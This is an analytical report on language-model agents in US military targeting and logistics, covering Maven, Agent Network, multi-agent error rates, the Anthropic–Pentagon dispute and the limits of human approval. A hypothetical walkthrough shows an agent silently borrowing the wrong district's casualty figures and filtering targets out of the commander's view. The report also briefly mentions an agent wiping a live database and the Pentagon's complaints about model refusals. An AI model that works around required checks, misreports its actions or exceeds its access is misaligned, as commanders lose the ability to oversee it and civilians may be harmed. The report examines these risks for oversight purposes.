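Fixed software follows steps that a programmer set in advance. When a detector's score passes 0.7, the program might open a target file, search for aircraft and alert an officer, always in that order. If cloud hides the site in the only image, the program carries on anyway or stops with an error. A language-model agent could look for a radar image instead, or check whether a drone will pass overhead soon. People still do much of this work by hand because programmers can't foresee all the awkward cases.

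The same flexibility makes an agent hard to test. A fixed program with three yes-or-no branches can take eight paths, and testers can try them all. An agent that chooses one of six tools at each of ten steps has 6¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 60 million.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent's cycle of commands and results in three short equations:

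αₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(αₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (αₜ, oₜ)

The history hₜ is everything the agent has done and read up to step t. The model's policy, π, uses that history to choose an action αₜ, such as a database search. The outside world, E, returns a result oₜ, and both the action and the result become part of the history. A wrong result at step 2 is therefore still in the history at step 9 and can influence every choice in between.

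### The hand-offs people still make

A staff does more than move targets across Maven's board, and the table lists six other hand-offs. "Documented" means a fielded product has the feature, and "demonstrated" means someone has shown it in a demonstration or exercise. "Proposed" means the idea's nearest example here is a different job. Classified practice may be more advanced.

| Hand-off | Nearest public example | Status for agents |
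|---|---|---|
| Requesting another sensor pass | A 2023 Palantir video in which an assistant sends a drone | Demonstrated, in a made-up scenario |
| Assembling the target file | Agents that gathered and compared sources in a 2026 exercise | Demonstrated in part |
| Drafting the legal summary | A Pentagon pilot that drafts routine contract terms | Proposed |
| Resolving airspace conflicts | Agents that assessed airfields for transport flights | Proposed for strikes |
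| Clearing intelligence for allies | A Maven portal with a language-model policy library | Documented as a feature |
| Ordering a second strike | An agent that suggested next steps from drone detections | Suggestions demonstrated, orders only proposed |

The disclosure portal is the furthest along. According to Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed, it tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, processes requests and automatically sends whatever can be released. It isn't clear whether the language model makes any of the release decisions or only looks up the rules. A mistake could leak a secret or keep a target file from an ally who knows, for example, that the target is a school.

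The evidence on target files comes from a vendor, the American company Danti. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* relays the company's account of Trojan Footprint 26, a special operations exercise in Europe where planners used its agents to work through unclassified satellite images, shipping data and news. The agents handle requests in parallel, compare sources and mark what is uncertain. These tasks cover much of the work a target file requires, but Danti gave no error rate.

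Automated legal drafting for strikes is further off than the contract pilot might suggest. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that about 90 per cent of the terms in such contracts are standard, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A legal summary for a strike depends on who is in the building and the target's military value that day, so much less of it can be copied from earlier summaries.

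The best account of agents in an actual war is about logistics. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed Ryan Samuelson, chief data and AI officer of the command that moves American troops and cargo. Samuelson said technicians sitting beside the operators built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the Iran war and ran them in Maven. One read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect flights, such as changes to overflight rights. Another gave the commander a summary of the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

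The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that the team used AI Hivemind, a Palantir product that coordinates agents inside Maven, and that about half of the tools are still in use. It notes that all the figures come from one official. None of the tools he described chose targets, though he said many of the others were classified.

Logistics is a lower-risk place to start than targeting. If the software overlooks a cable about closed airspace, the command will probably find out when a country turns a flight away, whereas nobody may notice that an agent overlooked a report that a building is now a school until after the strike.

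### Four systems

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to Maven. CSIS describes three of the platform's tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own data and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said such models can also look for patterns across thousands of vision detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

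In Palantir's 2023 video, an analyst asks the assistant about enemy equipment near a border, has it send a drone for a closer look and then requests three ways to attack. The analyst chooses each step, so this assistant doesn't run the workflow. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an agent went a little further by taking detections from drone sensors and recommending what to do next.

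Thunderforge is a project for planning whole campaigns. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. The first users were to be the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Agents would help staff draft plans, test them in simulations and compare the results. Staff usually have days to read a campaign plan, so they are much more likely to catch a mistake in one than in a strike on a moving launcher.

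COA-GPT is an Army research project that uses a language model to plan courses of action (COAs). Goecks and Waytowich (2024), of the Army Research Laboratory, gave the model a mission and a description of the terrain in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The model assigned a task to every friendly unit within seconds, and a person could ask for changes in plain language. Its plans scored better than those of older AI methods but lost more friendly troops, which a commander could not have known from the scores alone. COA-GPT is barely an agent under the definition used here, because it writes a whole plan instead of choosing one tool after another.

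The Pentagon's Agent Network comes closest to an agent for targeting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced it in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company that specialises in coordinating agents, are working on it with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing but gave no fielding date, and outsiders can't easily tell whether any of the three commands now uses it in operations. Newsroom America reports that the office in charge was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November.

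According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This rules out an agent that sends a strike order by itself, but an agent could still decide which of several thousand objects a commander hears about, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons treats that as cueing rather than target selection.

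### From a question to three options

Suppose a commander types at six in the evening, "Which launchers near the port can we hit before dawn, and how?" An agent might handle the request as follows.

1. *Search.* The agent has to decide what "near" means and how old a sighting can be. It searches within 50 kilometres for detections from the past 24 hours and finds 14. A 48-hour search would have found 23, so **nine objects have already disappeared**.
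2. *Second look.* Five of the 14 have poor images, and the only free drone can reach two before midnight. The agent picks the two nearest to the drone, which turn out to be launchers, and drops the other three as unconfirmed.
3. *Files.* It opens the remaining 11 records. It drops four objects that look like farm equipment and two that stand beside a hospital.
4. *Civilian harm.* It runs the collateral damage program on the last five. For one of them the program returns an error, because nobody has entered population figures for that district. The agent uses the neighbouring district's figures and gets an estimate of two deaths.
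5. *Weapons.* It calls the pairing program, which needs a value for each target. The agent gives all five the same value, although an intercepted message that it never opened suggests that one launcher has no missiles left.
6. *Summary.* It ranks the matches by time to strike and writes up the top three.

The commander sees three options, each with a picture, a weapon and a casualty estimate, and she can reject them all. But the agent has already filtered out 20 of the 23 objects, and the screen doesn't show that one casualty estimate uses figures for the wrong place.

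Commanders have long relied on staff officers to narrow down their options, and a tired officer might have made every one of these choices. But a commander could ask the officer about them, and he would probably remember borrowing the population figures. She can ask the agent too, but a language model's explanation of what it did isn't always accurate, so the record of the commands it ran is better evidence.

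An agent differs most from older software at the fourth step. A fixed program would have stopped at the missing figures, and somebody would have had to deal with them. The agent worked around them, as it was designed to. A force could allow such workarounds for searches but not for required checks. Ordinary code could block the display of any option whose estimate doesn't use the right district's data, whatever the agent has written. The screen could also list what the agent excluded and why, so the commander could ask for the 48-hour search.

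Agent Network may start work without a question from a commander. If its agents scan continuously, they also select which developments are worth her attention, and she can't easily ask about the ones they leave out.

### Long tasks and teams of agents

An agent that makes 30 choices, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, gets all 30 right about 74 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. That figure is too low for errors the agent can notice and correct, as when a search returns nothing and it tries again, but about right for plausible wrong answers, such as the estimate of two deaths.

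Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues from computing theory that language models can't be trusted with some tasks. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* summarises his reasoning. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, or piece of text, that it handles. If a task takes more calculation than that allows, the model can't work out the answer and may make one up. That seems right for a model working alone, but an agent can hand the weapon assignment problem to another program. The agent must still supply the right inputs and notice when the answer makes no sense, and Sikka's theorem doesn't establish how well it does either.

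Kim and colleagues tested agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Agents working alone succeeded 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from about 32 per cent on web research to 63 per cent on office work. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.

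In this study, errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams of agents, whose members never communicate, and 4.4 times under central coordination. A claim based on the study wrongly attributes the first figure to decentralised teams.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Each works alone, and a program joins the answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
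| Decentralised | The agents debate until they agree | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus some direct exchanges | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the agents' written records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not as a count of wrong answers. Decentralised teams had a figure of 7.8 and still succeeded slightly more often than single agents. Independent teams had a figure of about 17, but they failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent). Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

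The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, centralised teams did 81 per cent better than single agents. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Targeting includes both kinds of task. Several agents could usefully search imagery, intercepts and maps at once, but choosing a weapon, estimating the harm and clearing the airspace depend on one another. A bigger bomb changes the casualty estimate, which may change the choice of weapon again. The results suggest using a team to gather information and a single agent, or ordinary software, for the rest.

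In centralised teams, a lead agent also reduced errors caused by losing track of earlier information, from between 16 and 25 per cent to 8 per cent. These errors matter in targeting, where an agent might, for example, forget the restriction "day attack only".

None of the tasks was much like targeting, however. The researchers knew the right answers and could score every attempt, whereas a force may never learn who was in a car it hit. No adversary was hiding the financial filings or planting false ones, and a failed software repair could be tried again, unlike a mistaken strike. The study is therefore some evidence about how to organise agents, but its error rates would not carry over to a strike.

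Checking by a lead agent takes more computing power. Centralised teams took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent. Computing power is already short on the Pentagon's secure networks, and James Mazol, a senior research official, called it "a huge challenge" in remarks that Harper reported. A command short of computing power may be tempted to drop the checking agent first.

An intelligence security official told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told the outlet that he had seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database. He said the danger is a confident agent running without limits, a record of its actions, or a person responsible for its decisions.

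### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Until this year, Maven's language features ran on Claude, the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, when the two sides renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon wanted to replace both limits with a clause allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, the day before the Iran war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's products. He also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to companies from hostile countries.

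American policy permits autonomous weapons, so the disputed clause, "any lawful use", would include them. But Anthropic's limit doesn't seem to cover most of the agents described here, because a person formally approves each target in Maven, and the Pentagon says the same of Agent Network. Claude could apparently have compiled the commander's three options without breaking Anthropic's terms.

The Pentagon argues that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier's restrictions could endanger troops. The law firm Steptoe's summary of the case, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), lists the Pentagon's evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model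 refused a request during a mission.

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for saying it was worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. It also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

The Pentagon's worry about refusals is reasonable, because an agent that stops at step four of six leaves an officer with an incomplete plan. But any model that failed or fell behind would cause a similar problem, and the military had made things worse by depending on a single one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has called that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute. Without blacklisting anyone, the Pentagon could have solved most of the problem by keeping a second model on standby.

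The evidence on agents also gives some support to Anthropic's limit on weapons. If agents fail at a large share of long tasks, it is too early to let one select and engage targets by itself. The Pentagon could agree and still object to a company making the rule, since elected officials answer for how the country fights. It is harder to say whether a supplier that openly declines one use may be excluded from all defence work, and two courts have given different answers under different laws.

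- In August, a federal judge in California found the designation under one law unlawful. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judge held that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism.
- On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a second law by two votes to one. The majority said that this law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the Pentagon didn't need to show a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought that it did.

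The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not decide whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed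 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What replaced Claude

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have taken over at least part of Claude's work in Maven. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Michael also said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. Google's Gemini is available on GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon portal, alongside models from OpenAI and xAI.

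Other people dispute Michael's timing. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a BBC report from October 5 in which an official said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Perhaps Palantir had moved its main functions off Claude while some users kept older tools that ran on it. Otherwise, either Michael or the BBC's sources were mistaken.

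Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are not "plug and play".

Replacing the model can change an agent's behaviour even if its tools and screens stay the same. A new model might search 48 hours back instead of 24, or stop when population figures are missing instead of borrowing some. Michael's comparison covered speed and user preference, which would not reveal such changes. A command could check for them by giving both agents the same 200 past requests and comparing the targets they dropped. If the lists differed in 50 cases, analysts could examine those 50 before anyone relied on the new agent.

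With several suppliers, one company's model could also check another's. But when Kim and colleagues mixed models in early tests on web research tasks, debating teams did only 2 percentage points better, and teams with a lead agent did about 13 points worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

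## Human approval and the time left for judgment

The Pentagon's public position is that commanders remain in charge of every decision, whichever company's model assembles the options. Being in charge can mean giving *approval*, a recorded yes from someone with the authority to attack, or exercising *judgment*, which means weighing the reasons for and against the attack. Judgment requires information, time and the freedom to refuse.

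Suppose two officers each approve a strike on the launcher in the farmyard, and the system records both approvals identically. One officer only read the label before approving. The other opened the video, noticed children's washing on the line, and had a colleague confirm that the family had left.

A person can be "in the loop" and still be unable to intervene usefully. According to Wood and Rebera (2026) in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, she may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow, or may trust the machine too much. They add that a program can correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss a moral reason not to attack him.

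### Seconds per target

The average time a reviewer has for each target is easy to work out:

seconds per target = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ targets per hour

The table uses rates from earlier in this report. One officer estimated that he could approve 30 targets an hour without Maven and 80 with it, and the Army's goal was 1,000 decisions an hour. The last column is a rough guess.

| Targets an hour | Reviewers | Seconds each | What a reviewer could check |
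|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 120 | A short file, its dates and one video clip |
| 80 | 1 | 45 | One image against its label |
| 1,000 | 20 | 72 | One image, its label and its date |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.6 | The label |

An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the path of an American strike. At 80 targets an hour, or 45 seconds each, that would have left five seconds to realise what it meant and raise the alarm. Even 45 seconds is too short to find out who is in a building. In Gaza, tracing the residents' phones could take more than an hour.

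The formula leaves out earlier work by other people. If analysts spent a week on a bridge's file, an officer may need only a minute to confirm that nothing has changed. She is then relying on their judgment, which is reasonable if they did the work and it is still current.

An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. If 20 reviewers have an hour to check 1,000 candidates, 900 of them might plainly be tractors and trailers that can be dismissed in four seconds each. Those dismissals would take one of the reviewers' 20 working hours, leaving more than 11 minutes for each of the other 100 candidates. But the formula overestimates the time available for judgment if files load slowly or reviewers are tired. If two people have to read every file, each has half as much time per file.

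American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. A single reviewer would have had 86 seconds for each target, but with ten on duty at a time, each reviewer would have had more than 14 minutes per target. That would take about 30 people in three shifts, which is not many for a campaign of that size. The pace of the strikes didn't by itself rule out a careful final review of each target, though checking the underlying intelligence takes much longer.

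### Decisions before and after the click

Much of the judgment happens before a reviewer opens a file. Developers decide which pictures or people to label as examples, and officers choose the score something needs to appear on a list. Staff give each target a value for the pairing software, and commanders set casualty thresholds. These people may have days to think and lawyers to consult, but they decide about kinds of cases and can't know who will be in a particular house on a given night.

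These early decisions also affect far more targets than any single approval. An officer who lowers a cut-off can add hundreds of people to a list in a minute, but a reviewer can remove them only one at a time and may not know that the cut-off has changed. Wood and colleagues see a special danger in software that nominates targets, because it lets people offload the decision about who might live or die. They also warn that the way the software presents a recommendation can predispose people to accept it.

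During the review, the officer can consider facts specific to this target and moment. She can ask for another image, delay the strike or refuse it. After she approves, a crew may still be able to abort if someone is watching and the weapon allows it.

After a strike, somebody has to decide whether a mistake was a single lapse or a fault that will recur, and whether to change the system. The Pentagon has few people to help with this. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, reported by KJZZ, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts as of February.

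### Does approving every strike preserve judgment?

Officials often defend these systems by saying that a person approves every strike. This preserves human judgment only if a person does approve each strike, is able to judge it, and receives the file while the important choices are still open.

For now, a person probably approves each strike. Israel says so, and the officers who criticised Lavender also described people approving the strikes. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The quote does not specify which decisions count as critical. RUSI's analysts consider the degree of human oversight in the Iran strikes unclear.

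The practice may also change. According to NDTV, the military revised its targeting manual in April 2026 without publishing it, and the new version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under monitoring, an action needs no approval and goes ahead unless a person stops it in time, so a moment's distraction has the same effect as approval. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that under the manual, forces should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

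Whether the person can judge each strike is much more doubtful. According to +972 Magazine's sources, an officer in Gaza spent about 20 seconds checking only that a target was male, and so lacked information as well as time. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites later Washington Post reporting in a footnote, which describes the early claims of seconds-long reviews as probably incorrect and says Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If that is right, reviewers may have had more time, but commanders had already made the most important judgment for them by deciding which confidence levels to accept.

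CNN's sources said senior commanders went ahead with the Minab strike despite warnings that some target records needed review. If this unconfirmed account is true, those commanders had relevant information and the authority to wait, and they made a bad judgment. An officer lower down who saw only the outdated file would not have known there was a reason to wait.

By the time a target file reaches the officer who approves the strike, the software has already dropped some targets and selected the evidence on the rest, so many of the important choices are no longer open. The officer can still stop the strike, and that power is worth keeping because it gives the force a last chance to catch a mistake. But the officer's approval doesn't show that anyone weighed the reasons for the attack.

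### Experiments on automation bias

An officer with enough time may still defer to the software because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for other evidence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this bias in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The results, published in 2024, resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially overconfident. Participants were more likely to change their answers when told that their adviser had been thoroughly tested.

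For *What is Human in Judgment?*, they and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's academy, gave the same test to 236 cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants judged whether each aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could keep or change their own. The results below on AI advice come from the five easier rounds, in which all three features were visible enough to check.

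| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all counted rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates don't overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public). Sensibly, the cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested rather than still in testing.

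The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were also better at the task. The public was right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The researchers call the behaviour in the last row "algorithm aversion". But the number of rounds counted is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant had already given the AI's answer. Participants who already agreed with a correct AI had no reason to switch, so 44 per cent probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The same method would understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because participants who had already made the AI's mistake couldn't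 switch to it.

Rejecting a system's correct advice can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often officers would approve a wrong target in a war. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst using Maven usually sees the software's label first. The AI was also wrong half the time, which keeps people suspicious. The paper cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation, so a targeting system that is nearly always right might make its users less wary.

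The design couldn't test errors of omission either, such as failing to notice a family because the software raised no alert. No lives depended on the answers, and the cadets' reward for taking part was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the points in their course.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons date from 2012, and the latest published version is from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase or set a minimum review time.

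The directive is more specific about the conditions for using that judgment. Trained operators must be able to understand the screens easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment.

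Most new autonomous weapons need a senior review, in which three officials must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems, such as those that protect a base or ship by shooting down incoming missiles.

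The directive probably doesn't cover software that only ranks targets for a person. But if Pentagon lawyers treated the software and the armed drone it directs as one semi-autonomous weapon, the rules on testing, screens and training would apply, though not the senior review. Changing the combined system later so that it selected targets itself would normally require that review. A regional command couldn't lawfully make the change on its own.

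CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the kill chain itself should count as a weapon system. This would close much of the gap in the rules, because they would then cover the software that selects what an officer sees. She would still have only 45 seconds to decide unless the rules also addressed her workload.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days also requires a yearly review. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes its aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how Hegseth would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December.

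### Remedies and the military's objections

Minimum review times, rate limits, logged refusals and independent second sources could protect a reviewer's judgment. No published trial seems to have tested the first three in targeting, so the case for them is based mostly on reasoning.

A *minimum review time* would keep the approve button locked for, say, two minutes. The obvious military objection is that a launcher may fire sooner. The unpublished manual goes further and, according to NDTV, argues that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But the Pentagon's directive already provides separately for defence against incoming attacks. A force could likewise exempt targets that are about to fire and keep the delay for buildings.

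A reviewer could let a two-minute minimum review time pass without assessing the target. Wood and Rebera argue that good judgment can't be reduced to rules, and a timer can't ensure it. The minimum could still help an officer whose superiors are pressing her for more targets, because they couldn't get her approval any sooner.

A *rate limit* would cap how many targets each reviewer may approve in an hour but let her decide how to divide the time. With a limit of 12, she would have an average of five minutes per target, but she might spend one minute on an isolated radar and 20 on an apartment block. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, and a rate limit is a simple way to ration it.

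Four reviewers on duty, each limited to 12 targets an hour, could have handled the first day's strikes in Iran. Commanders could still object to the limit because wars often begin with a surge, when delay may lead to deaths on their own side. In a larger emergency, a commander could lift the limit and sign for the decision, which would record who gave reviewers less time.

Logging refusals would show whether reviewers ever reject a target. If one target in 20 is wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, she should refuse about 20 of every 800. If she approves all 800, either the list is much more accurate than that, she isn't really checking, or she doesn't feel free to refuse. The military would probably object that paperwork takes time away from the next target and that officers will worry about being judged in hindsight. Both are good reasons to keep each log entry short.

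A log can also discourage refusals. In September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any rejected request must come with a signed explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November, so details may have changed. Signed explanations may well expose needless obstruction, and the memo doesn't cover strike approvals. But if a similar rule did, refusing a strike would take more work than approving it. Requiring a one-line reason for either answer would avoid that.

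Independent second sources have the best research support. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review that found the most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A second analyst could examine separate evidence and record an answer before seeing the software's label, much as the cadets did. At ten minutes per target, checking 300 targets a day would take 50 hours, or seven analysts on eight-hour shifts.

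The military can fairly object that separate evidence doesn't always exist. If a single drone saw a car for one minute, adding analysts won't produce a second source. The commander then has to decide whether one source is enough, and the file should show that there is only one.
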